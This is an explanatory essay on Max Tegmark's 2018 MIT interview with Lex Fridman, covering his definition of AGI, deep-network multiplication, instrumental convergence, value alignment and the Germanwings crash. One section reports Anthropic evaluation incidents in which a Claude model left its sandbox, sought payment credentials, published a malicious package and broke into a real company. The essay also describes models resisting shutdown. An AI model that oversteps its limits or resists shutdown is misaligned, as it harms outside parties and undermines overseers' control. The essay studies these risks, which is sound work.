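# Max Tegmark's "Life 3.0" session for MIT's 2018 course on artificial general intelligence

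## The recording, the course and the book

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked on cosmology for about 25 years before turning to artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, and in 2017 published *Life 3.0*, a popular book on what advanced AI could mean for humanity. In 2018 Lex Fridman, who taught an MIT course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), filmed an 82-minute conversation with him. AGI usually means a machine that can do everything people can, at least as well as they do. Tegmark argues in the conversation that nothing in physics rules out such a machine, and that people should work out what future they want before anyone builds one.

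### A conversation made for a course

The recording is an interview, though people often call it a guest lecture. Fridman opens the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark* by saying that he got the chance to sit down with Tegmark "as part of" the course, and he also describes a conversation on the podcast site's page for the audio version. They probably spoke in Tegmark's office, since Tegmark mentions that students come "right here" into his office for career advice.

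Tegmark probably did not also speak in the classroom. A copy of the course schedule in Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程:通用人工智能* (2018) lists ten sessions, none of them Tegmark's. By the opening class Fridman had added speakers, including Stephen Wolfram, but not Tegmark. Tegmark is also missing from MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI*, though that page is only a selection and is weak evidence on its own. Fridman did tell the opening class that the course would continue through 2018 with more speakers and with conversations on video, which fits the recording he then made with Tegmark.

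The video came out on 19 April 2018, according to the list of Fridman's uploads in Summify's *Lex Fridman*. Summify is an aggregator, but its date for the class talk by Wolfram (2018) matches an archived copy of that video. The audio version followed on 26 August, according to My Podcast Data's *Lex Fridman Podcast*. When Tegmark returned for a second interview, Fridman introduced the first as episode number one of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

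The course, 6.S099, ran at MIT in January 2018 and took an engineering approach to human-level intelligence. In the class talk *MIT AGI*, Tenenbaum (2018) described how understanding the human mind and brain could help engineers design machines that explain, imagine and plan. Fridman said in the opening class that the mission was to "engineer intelligence". He thought people too often treated AGI as a black box, assuming that somebody had already built it and going straight to whether robots would kill everyone or bring about a utopia. Fridman called safety and ethics extremely important, but saw little use in discussing them without also looking hard at the methods inside the box, because he thought the real disagreement was over how difficult AGI is to build.

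He also warned against the opposite mistake, made by engineers who tell themselves that they are just scientists. He had the makers of the atomic bomb in mind. One of the student projects, EthicalCar, put this warning into practice. Students trained a simulated car to get from one point to another among unpredictable pedestrians, and had to decide how heavily to weigh harm to a pedestrian against speed in the loss function, the score that the program learns to minimize.

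For much of their conversation, Tegmark and Fridman take the arrival of AGI as given and discuss what follows, the approach that Fridman had called over-represented. They begin by discussing aliens, and Tegmark guesses that humans are the only beings in the observable universe to have developed telescopes and computers. He sees this as a reason to be careful with human civilisation. They then discuss consciousness, self-preservation and the fear of death. About 24 minutes in, Tegmark defines intelligence and then AGI. They go on to creativity and to value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to adopt human goals and keep them. Next they discuss how machines could explain themselves, proofs that software is safe, deep learning and quantum computers. The last 15 minutes are about love, jobs, the goals a society might set itself, and how life could spread through the cosmos for billions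 of years.

Neither Tegmark nor Fridman names the Asilomar principles or the 2015 research priorities, the two Future of Life Institute documents closest to the subject. The institute comes up only in Fridman's introduction.

### The stages of life and the rising water

The book's title refers to a scheme that classifies life by how much of itself it can redesign. Tegmark explained the first part of this scheme in Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because they cannot learn during their lifetimes, so only evolution can change what they do. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn, which Tegmark compares to installing new software. He grew up speaking Swedish and later, as he puts it, installed an English module. Life 3.0, which does not yet exist on Earth, could redesign its body as well as its mind. The book's candidate is a future AI that rewrites its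 own program and builds itself new hardware. People with pacemakers or artificial knees have taken only a very small step in that direction. Tegmark does not go through these stages in the recording.

Fridman brings up another picture from the book, which Tegmark took from the roboticist Hans Moravec. It shows human abilities as a landscape, where height represents how hard a task is for a machine and the rising water represents what machines can already do. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands and went under decades ago, and chess and Go followed. Science, art and AI design are on high ground. The picture helps explain why progress can look harmless for a long time to people whose skills are on high ground. But it treats the heights as fixed and known in advance, and researchers have often been wrong about which tasks would be hard for machines.

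Tegmark defines intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals", a definition that doesn't involve consciousness. He kept it broad to avoid what he calls carbon chauvinism, the belief that only things made of carbon can be smart or conscious. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, counts as quite intelligent under this definition even though it has no concept of being switched off.

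Tegmark says that no single number can measure intelligence, because people can be good at different goals, such as investing or writing poetry. Calling one system more intelligent than another therefore has a clear meaning only if it does at least as well on every goal in question. Otherwise somebody has to decide which goals count for more. The definition of AGI avoids this problem by requiring a machine to match people on all goals. Tegmark said in 2018 that no machine could match even a child in general intelligence. He thought that a machine that could independently come up with a proof like Andrew Wiles's of Fermat's Last Theorem would probably be quite close to AGI.

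When asked where human level begins, Tegmark first gives an answer he calls glib, which is that a machine must be better than any human at all cognitive tasks. He is more interested in a slightly lower bar, which machines reach when they beat people at AI programming and at learning in general. In the landscape metaphor, this is when the water reaches AI design. Machines can then get better at anything else by studying it. Google could replace 40,000 engineers with 40,000 equivalent pieces of software, and the pace of research would no longer depend on years-long human development cycles.

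### Why the material should not matter

Tegmark says that many people dismiss AGI as science fiction because they think intelligence can exist only in living things. In response, he compares himself to a water bottle. "I am a blob of quarks and electrons", he says, and so is the bottle. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and the bottle contains the same two kinds as a brain, up and down. Since the ingredients are the same, Tegmark attributes his greater intelligence to "the pattern of the information processing", and concludes that no law of physics prevents people from building very intelligent machines.

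This argument deals well with the idea that brains contain some special substance, but it needs another premise to apply to computers. Sand and steel also consist of the same quarks and electrons, yet nobody can make a cable out of sand. Tegmark must also assume that thinking is more like adding than like bearing a load. An abacus and a phone can do the same sum, although they have almost nothing physical in common. The book calls this substrate independence.

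The brain has dozens of types of neuron, and scientists had long argued over whether intelligence requires them. In the later conversation, Tegmark says he thinks AlphaZero settles the matter, because it uses only one very simple type. He suspects that the brain is so complicated because it also had to assemble itself, repair itself and be something that evolution could reach. Engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone built a mechanical bird, and he expects them to build AGI before anyone fully understands the brain. AlphaZero is decent evidence that one type of neuron is enough for board games, but a game-playing program could not support the bigger claim that one type is enough for everything people do.

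Tegmark once calculated how long a quantum state in a neuron would survive the random noise around it. In the recording he gives the answer as about 10⁻²¹ seconds, far too short to be useful in thinking. This counts against the objection that the brain is a quantum computer that ordinary chips could never match.

The bottle comes up again when Fridman wonders whether nature might already contain an AGI that people cannot talk to. Tegmark grants that the raw processing power is there. A human-built computer would have to do a ridiculous amount of work to predict what the water in the bottle will do in the next five seconds, and the water just does it. But the bottle cannot write a book or give an interview, so he concludes that it does not have AGI.

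### Multiplying a thousand numbers

A machine could be physically possible and still need more parts than the universe has atoms. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) start from a puzzle about this in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* Their example is a program that takes a photograph of a million grey pixels and gives the probability that it shows a cat. If each pixel has 256 possible shades, there are 256 to the power of a million possible photographs. An arbitrary rule for sorting them would need a list with one probability for each, which is far more entries than the roughly 10⁷⁸ atoms in the universe. Yet networks with a few million adjustable numbers sort such photographs well.

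Lin and colleagues answer that almost all of those rules interest nobody. The laws of physics make images, sounds and other data very regular. Nearby pixels tend to be related, for example, and a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Only a tiny fraction of all possible rules respect such regularities, and these are largely the ones that a network of modest size can represent. In the recording, Tegmark suggests that evolution gave animals neural networks for this reason.

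Multiplication is the paper's simplest example of what depth adds. An artificial neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, written σ. Four such neurons can multiply two numbers, u and v, to a good approximation:

uv ≈ ( σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v) ) / 4σ₂

Close to zero, any smooth curve looks like σ(s) ≈ σ₀ + σ₁s + σ₂s²/2, where the coefficients are fixed numbers. Adding σ(s) and σ(−s) cancels the middle term and leaves 2σ₀ + σ₂s². Do this for s = u+v, do it again for s = u−v, and subtract. The constants cancel, and what remains is σ₂ times (u+v)² − (u−v)², which equals 4σ₂uv. Division by 4σ₂ gives the product. (The curve must bend at the point in question, so σ₂ cannot be zero, but a constant added to the input can always shift a curve to a place where it bends.)

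The approximation is good only for small inputs, so the network first shrinks the numbers and then scales the result back up. With the exponential function as the curve, the network computes 3 times 2 as about 6.13 if it first divides both numbers by 10, and as 6.0013 if it divides them by 100.

A deep network multiplies 1,000 numbers in ten rounds. It multiplies them in pairs to get 500 products, multiplies those in pairs to get 250, and continues until one number is left. This takes 999 multiplications at four neurons each, or 3,996 neurons, plus a couple more to carry a number forward when a round starts with an odd number of values. The total is about 4,000, the figure Tegmark gives Fridman.

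A network with a single hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output) has to take in all the numbers at once instead of working in rounds. The four neurons above cover the four ways of putting a plus or a minus in front of u and v. The same method needs eight neurons for three numbers and 2ⁿ for n numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that no network with a single hidden layer can do it with fewer. For 1,000 numbers, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ neurons, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros.

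Most of the saving in neurons comes from the first few extra layers. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) calculates the savings at intermediate depths by letting each layer multiply its inputs in groups. With three hidden layers and groups of ten, multiplying 1,000 numbers takes 113,664 neurons. The paper also shows that a single layer still needs 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers under the usual test of accuracy, where the error only has to be as small as one likes over a chosen range of inputs. For a product, meeting this test is no harder than achieving the term-by-term match close to zero used in the earlier proof.

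These counts depend on the set-up. They hold for smooth curves, but many practical networks use a neuron called a ReLU, whose curve consists of two straight pieces. Rolnick and Tegmark point out that such a network needs more and more pieces as the required accuracy rises. If the inputs are only zeros and ones, a shallow network no longer has trouble multiplying them, because the product of a thousand bits is 1 only when they add up to 1,000, and one neuron can check that. Adding layers doesn't always help, since most polynomials in many variables need exponentially many neurons however many layers the network has. Depth does help with polynomials that have few terms, which Rolnick and Tegmark say include many natural functions.

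The result explains why engineers stack layers, and it removes one reason to think useful networks must be impossibly large. It is little help in predicting when AGI might arrive. As Tegmark says, multiplying a list of numbers takes a few lines of ordinary code, and nobody has shown that everything people can do has the same convenient structure. When he discusses dates in the recording, he relies on opinions instead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected AGI to take at least hundreds of years, while perhaps half of the AI researchers in recent polls expected it within decades.

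Lin and colleagues list learnability, how quickly a network can learn good settings, separately from what it can express and how efficiently, and their paper is about the last two. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) takes up their argument and argues that the real interest lies in how networks find the functions that work. Lin and colleagues worked out their multiplier's settings by algebra, but nobody can do that for a network that recognises dogs, so it has to be trained. A few minutes after the multiplication example, Tegmark describes training to Fridman as a search for the lowest point in a landscape with one dimension for every adjustable number. He calls that search super hard and wonders whether quantum computers might one day help.

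## Why a harmless goal could set a machine against people

About 19 minutes into the recording, Fridman suggests that a mind might need a body because it needs something to preserve. Tegmark calls this anthropomorphic. Animals have a survival instinct because those without one died out, but engineers can design minds that evolution could never produce. Somebody who backed themselves up every five minutes would lose only five minutes of experience in a plane crash, and might not mind very much. So AGI need not have a survival instinct. But Tegmark thinks some people go too far by concluding that there is nothing to worry about because engineers can build whatever they like, and he gives the counterexample of a robot that cooks dinner.

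### The dinner robot

In Tegmark's example, an owner tells a robot to go to the shop, buy food and cook an Italian meal. On the way, somebody mugs the robot and tries to break it. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't cook the meal if it is broken, so it has a reason to run away or defend itself. Staying intact is an instrumental goal, which a machine pursues only because it helps with another goal. Tegmark adds that a more ambitious goal would probably lead an AGI to acquire resources too. He traces some concerns about AGI safety to unintended subgoals like these.

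Tegmark credits the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro made it in his paper "The Basic AI Drives". In the abstract in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that systems that seek goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, he explains the argument step by step, using a chess-playing robot as the example.

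The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. These include improving its own software, which would help it in every later game. The robot also has a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its money. Economists have shown that an agent free of such flaws behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single score, its utility function. A robot whose utility function counts only chess has a reason to keep that function unchanged, because a future version with a different one would play less chess. It also has a reason to stop people from turning it off and a reason to gather resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out that money would buy chess books and lessons. Omohundro says the result would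 behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The step about being turned off is the simplest. Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to friends, while very smart adults still argue loudly against it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals would help with nearly all final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it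 suggests an inner urge, and people can pursue an intermediate goal without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources a machine will seek. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty, but the machine keeps checking as long as no other action would serve its goal better. Bostrom adds that an agent without easy ways to acquire or use resources may find that they aren't worth the trouble, and that rivals may have taken them already.

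### The example in numbers

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the robot scores 1 if dinner reaches the table and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot runs from the mugger, it has a 90% chance of escaping intact. If it ignores the mugger and keeps walking, it has a 20% chance. An intact robot gets dinner to the table 95% of the time.

Run: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

Keep walking: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19

A robot that picks the higher number runs, although nobody gave it any points for surviving.

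If a stranger's bicycle is within reach, taking it raises the chance of escape to 98% and the chance of dinner to 0.931, so the robot takes it. This is a small example of a machine acquiring resources to serve its goal, and it harms the stranger because the score doesn't count the stranger's loss. If the designer subtracts 0.1 for theft, taking the bicycle scores only 0.831, and the robot runs on foot instead. But a designer can only penalize harms that somebody has thought of.

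Next, suppose that the owner wants to switch the robot off before it starts cooking. Under the original score, allowing this is worth 0 and dodging the owner is worth 0.95, so the robot dodges. The designer can remove the incentive by giving the robot 0.95 points whenever its owner switches it off, the same score it could have expected from carrying on. Both options are then worth 0.95, and if dodging uses even a little battery, the robot does better by letting the owner switch it off. It still runs from muggers, because the designer gave it no points for being smashed.

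Small errors in the compensation break the fix. If the designer sets it at 1, the robot gains by provoking its owner into switching it off. At 0.9, the robot again has a reason to avoid being switched off. Even at exactly 0.95, it has no reason to repair the switch if a wire comes loose.

The conclusion depends on more than intelligence. The machine must choose actions by their predicted effect on a future outcome. It must also be able to protect itself, though a robot bolted to a kitchen counter may not be. And its goal must leave out anything that would outweigh the benefit of protecting itself, such as harm to bystanders or the owner's wish to stop it. Rules outside the goal protect people less well than a goal that includes these concerns. Omohundro argues that if designers merely block a machine from changing its own code, it will look for a way around the block, perhaps by building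 a second machine to do the work.

The machine's model of the world must also include the fact that people can break it or switch it off, which AlphaZero's does not. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said in *Teach Your Robots Well*, a World Science Festival panel that included Tegmark, that nobody yet knew how to get machines to learn models of the world by watching it, as babies do. This was a fair reason for calm about the systems of that time, but it is a weaker one in 2026, when AI agents write at length about the computers they run on and the limits of their access.

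### Competence, malice and the rhinoceros

Tegmark says the real concern with AGI is competence. He attributes the worry that machines will suddenly turn evil to watching too many bad science-fiction films. If a human and a more intelligent AGI have different goals, he expects the AGI to get its way. His example is a kind of rhinoceros that people had driven to extinction a few years earlier. He says those people weren't "evil rhino haters" but were more intelligent than the rhinoceros and had different goals.

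The rhinoceros shows that a species can die out without anyone hating it. But poachers killed rhinos deliberately, for their horns, so the deaths were not a side effect of an unrelated project. Rhinos also had no part in designing humans, whereas people choose how to train an AI system, can test it and can decide not to release it.

Tegmark's hopeful example is a two-year-old, whose parents are far more intelligent than the child. This usually works out because the parents' goals are aligned with the child's. The comparison with AGI is limited because evolution and culture had already made most parents care about their children, without any effort by the child. With AGI, humans would be the less intelligent side and would have to create that care themselves. Children also eventually catch up with their parents, and until then other adults can step in when parents do harm.

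Tegmark's claim that the more intelligent side wins follows partly from his definition of intelligence as success at goals. But a machine could be far better than people at mathematics and still lose a struggle over its power supply. The claim holds for a machine that is better at everything relevant to the conflict, and only when its goals conflict with people's.

### Understand, adopt, retain

Tegmark calls value alignment the number one issue to solve. He separates the question of whose values to use from the technical problem, which he divides into three tasks: making a machine understand human goals, adopt them and retain them.

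Understanding what people want is hard because they leave most of it unsaid. In chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark imagines a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car follows the request literally, and the passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. This part of the problem looks easier than it did in 2018, since language models now usually infer that such a passenger also wants to arrive safely and legally.

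A machine can understand a goal without adopting it, just as a salesman can know that a customer wants to save money without sharing that goal. Good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that a machine has adopted the goal. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to produce more digits of pi, and which helps people because doing so currently gets it more digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would produce more digits, its behaviour would change at once.

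If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that agents have a reason to protect the goals they have, a machine would seem likely to retain its goals without its designers' help. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and doesn't depend on any one body. But he allows that an agent might change its goals in some cases, for example to win a partner's trust, or drop part of a goal that takes too much memory to store. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If they are right, designers can't count on a machine to keep good goals just because it is rational, but they also have less reason to assume it will defend bad ones.

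The book combines the three tasks into an argument about timing. An early machine is too limited to understand what people want. A much more capable one may understand but prevent anyone from changing its goals. Between these stages is a period when a machine understands what people want and they can still correct it. Tegmark warns that this period may be short, especially if machines begin to improve themselves. It seems to have begun already, since language models understand a great deal and developers still routinely retrain them. Nobody knows how long it will last, because that depends on how fast capabilities grow and on whether machines really come to resist correction, which critics of instrumental convergence dispute.

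### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto intelligence. He says humans have both intelligence and ambition because natural selection produced both, whereas an engineered mind has no such history. LeCun similarly traces the urge to dominate to life in social groups, and says that the people who most want power are rarely the smartest.

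Tegmark agrees with much of this. He tells Fridman that nobody should assume AGI will have "alpha male instincts", and the dinner robot has none. It runs because running makes dinner more likely. Pinker and LeCun's stronger objection to the robot example is that engineers build safeguards into their machines, since the argument depends on a goal that omits them. Whether engineers will manage to include them all is an engineering question that the theory of instrumental goals can't settle.

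In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions Bostrom's inference from the claim that resources would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow says a billion dollars would help with many of his own goals, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also says that the two claims may need separate treatment. Gallow gives the example of a machine, similar to Tegmark's robot, whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to build up resources would only delay it. This example counts against the inference that a machine would acquire resources, but the robot would still have reason to resist a mugger, because it couldn't deliver the milk if it were smashed.

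Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires came at random from all possible desires. Under his assumptions, for any two options with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to have desires that favour one as desires that favour the other. For every set of desires that favours running from the mugger, an equally likely opposite set favours staying to be smashed. Gallow concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. He does find that it would tend to favour options that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and favour options that leave more choices open later. He thinks these tendencies give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

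The balance comes from the way Gallow samples desires. He treats how much an agent likes one possible world as no guide to how much it likes a very similar one, which is not true of any goal that people would recognise. Gallow has replied to critics that the rest is standard decision theory, and asked which distribution of desires they would use instead. One reasonable answer is the goals that developers train into machines. Most of these involve finishing a task, which a machine can't do once it has been destroyed, so staying intact is useful much more than half the time. Whether a machine should also grab resources still depends on the drawbacks of doing so, as Gallow says.

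Sharadin raises a different difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts are adequate for this. A simple account is enough for the dinner robot, which only has to compare 0.855 with 0.19.

### What happened when a test reached the internet

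Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that Claude had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, described three cases. In September Anthropic added a fourth and published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each case Claude's task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

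In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was given the task of hacking a fictional company. It read that somebody there regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python code, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials to buy a phone number. Eventually it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security firm's database.

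The search for money closely resembles the case of the stranger's bicycle. Nobody had given Mythos 5 the goal of acquiring money or phone numbers, but it looked for them because they would help with the exercise. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, which supports Tegmark's view that a machine can cause harm without malice.

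Anthropic also found that the model's reasoning was biased, so it was not simply calculating the best route to its goal. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly stated this in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. In replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to state that it was real but did not significantly change its actions. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

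Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder to stay within the exercise, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. It evidently understood the rule but, in Tegmark's terms, had not reliably adopted it.

These were hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards, so the assigned goal was much less innocent than cooking dinner. Anthropic was also studying its own models. It at first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, and has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. The configuration error can't explain all of the behaviour, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

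The four incidents don't test the claim about self-preservation, because nothing in them threatened the models' survival. Researchers have separately reported that some models resist shutdown in tests.

Training appears to make a large difference. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including some that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task, because it worried that they made the model lazy. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

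## The research priorities and the Asilomar principles

The people who ran Anthropic's hacking exercises wrongly believed that the practice machine had no internet connection. Tegmark had helped describe this kind of failure years earlier, in a paper on what researchers should study to keep AI safe. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, lists open problems in economics, law and computer science. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper's terms help in judging several things Tegmark later said to Fridman.

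### A conference, a letter and $10 million

The paper grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded journalists and barred attendees from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people could talk candidly. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction.

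An open letter followed within a week. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has the same title as the paper and now has 11,251 signatures. Yann LeCun, who rejects the idea that intelligent machines will want to dominate, signed it. His signature is consistent with that view, because the letter contains nothing about extinction or superintelligence. It recommends research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

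The paper also discusses machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that people can support some research on such machines without thinking them likely, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Musk said that the researchers' agreement had persuaded him, and he pledged $10 million. Kumar (2015) announced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute planned to give about $7 million to 37 of the nearly 300 teams that had applied, and to keep $4 million for whichever areas turned out most promising. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy contributed the rest of the money, $1,186,000. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the first round at $6.5 million, which is probably the better figure, since the $7 million was a plan.

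Three of the projects were about machines that learn what people prefer by watching them. Another, led by Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, was about getting AI systems to explain their decisions. The institute later counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had made safety research look more legitimate to other AI researchers, but was unsure how large the benefits were or how much its own funding had contributed to them.

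### Building the system right, and building the right system

Russell and colleagues divide the near-term technical work into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means that a system that meets its requirement also behaves as people want ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means people can still correct it once it is running.

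Verification already worked for some ordinary software. Researchers had mathematically proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched a formal description of what it should do. But such a proof depends on knowing how the machine running the software behaves, and a robot also works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part.

Learning adds another difficulty. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". In a textbook version, a learner chooses among N possible rules and finds one that fits all its examples. It then needs about this many examples:

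(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. To guarantee an error rate of 1%, the network would need about 2.2 billion examples. Even then, the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, so it would no longer apply if a car that had learned to drive in California had to drive in snow.

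A machine that rewrites itself would also have to show that each new version is trustworthy. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove in the obvious way that another system much like itself is reliable. Russell and colleagues left open whether there is a way around this limit.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the general form of a safety proof as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, in which case the proof guarantees nothing, or if ψ is a bad requirement. The paper's example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its designer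 should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

In the Anthropic incidents, φ included the assumption that the machine was cut off from the internet. It would have been easy to prove correctly that a model on such a machine can't harm outside companies, but the proof would have been useless because the assumption was false. Russell and colleagues had suggested research on "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour people can't yet trust, and those incidents show how important it is to check that the container is closed.

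### The airliner and the mountain

Tegmark tells Fridman that people shouldn't wait for agreement on every value before putting any into machines. They should start with "kindergarten ethics", the values that nearly everybody accepts, such as that an airliner should never fly into a building or a mountain. He mentions the hijackers of 11 September 2001 and Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot who crashed a passenger jet into the Alps in 2015, killing over a hundred people. In Tegmark's account, Lubitz told the autopilot to go to a hundred metres, and the computer accepted the instruction even though it had maps.

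The French investigators' final report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), corrects the figures. The co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet (about 30 metres), the lowest value an A320 accepts. The aircraft hit the ground just over ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. An automatic warning to pull up sounded for the last 25 seconds, so the aircraft did have equipment that could detect the terrain, but it could only warn a pilot.

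The autopilot worked as its designers intended. Its requirement ψ was roughly that the aircraft should descend towards whatever altitude the pilot selects, and its unstated assumption φ was that the pilot wants a safe flight. The cockpit door had a similar flaw. After 2001, regulators required doors that attackers could not break down, on the assumption that any threat would come from the cabin. The A320's door had an emergency code in case the pilots were unconscious, but anyone in the cockpit could block it with a switch, so the captain could not get back in.

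A better ψ for the autopilot might be that the aircraft never flies within a set distance of the ground, except on approach to a runway. Its φ would be that the aircraft knows its position, has a complete map, and can stay in the air. In an emergency, some of these assumptions may be false. If both engines fail, the aircraft will come down anyway, and the pilots need to be free to choose a river or a field. If there is a fire on board, a field may be better than the nearest airport, where Tegmark would have the computer go. If the navigation data are wrong, the software may place a mountain where the runway is.

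Software designers could allow for these cases by letting pilots override the refusal, but then a suicidal pilot could override it too. A pilot can already disconnect an A320's autopilot by moving the sidestick far enough. Tegmark says of cars that most people who want to harm others lack the expertise to get round a built-in safeguard. This is a good argument for somebody who has hired a van, but a poor one for an airline pilot, who is likely to have that expertise. Tegmark suggests that the computer might also lock the cockpit door, but this would help only if nobody inside could fly the aircraft.

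The investigators faced the same trade-off with the cockpit door. They considered fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot who steps out, and a toilet inside the secure area, but recommended none of them because they judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater danger. Their eleven recommendations all concern pilots' health, the handling of medical information, and support for pilots who may lose their licence.

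Tegmark blames the lack of such safeguards on laziness, not disagreement. He is right that everybody shares the value, but stating the exceptions takes much more work, and a mistake in them could kill people in an emergency they would otherwise have survived. A modest version still seems worthwhile, because an autopilot that rejected an altitude setting of 100 feet over the Alps would at least have forced the co-pilot to fly the descent by hand.

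### Machines that people can understand

Tegmark wants more than good test results from machines that run power grids or weapons. He imagines a computer that recommends surgery and, when the patient asks why, can only answer that it trained on five terabytes of data. Similarly, if somebody asks why AlphaZero made a beautiful chess move, its makers can ultimately show only big tables of numbers. In his research, Tegmark aims to turn such a system into an equally intelligent one that people can understand more easily and "preferably even prove theorems on". He would trust a self-driving car more if somebody had proved that it would never swerve into oncoming traffic than if it had just never crashed so far.

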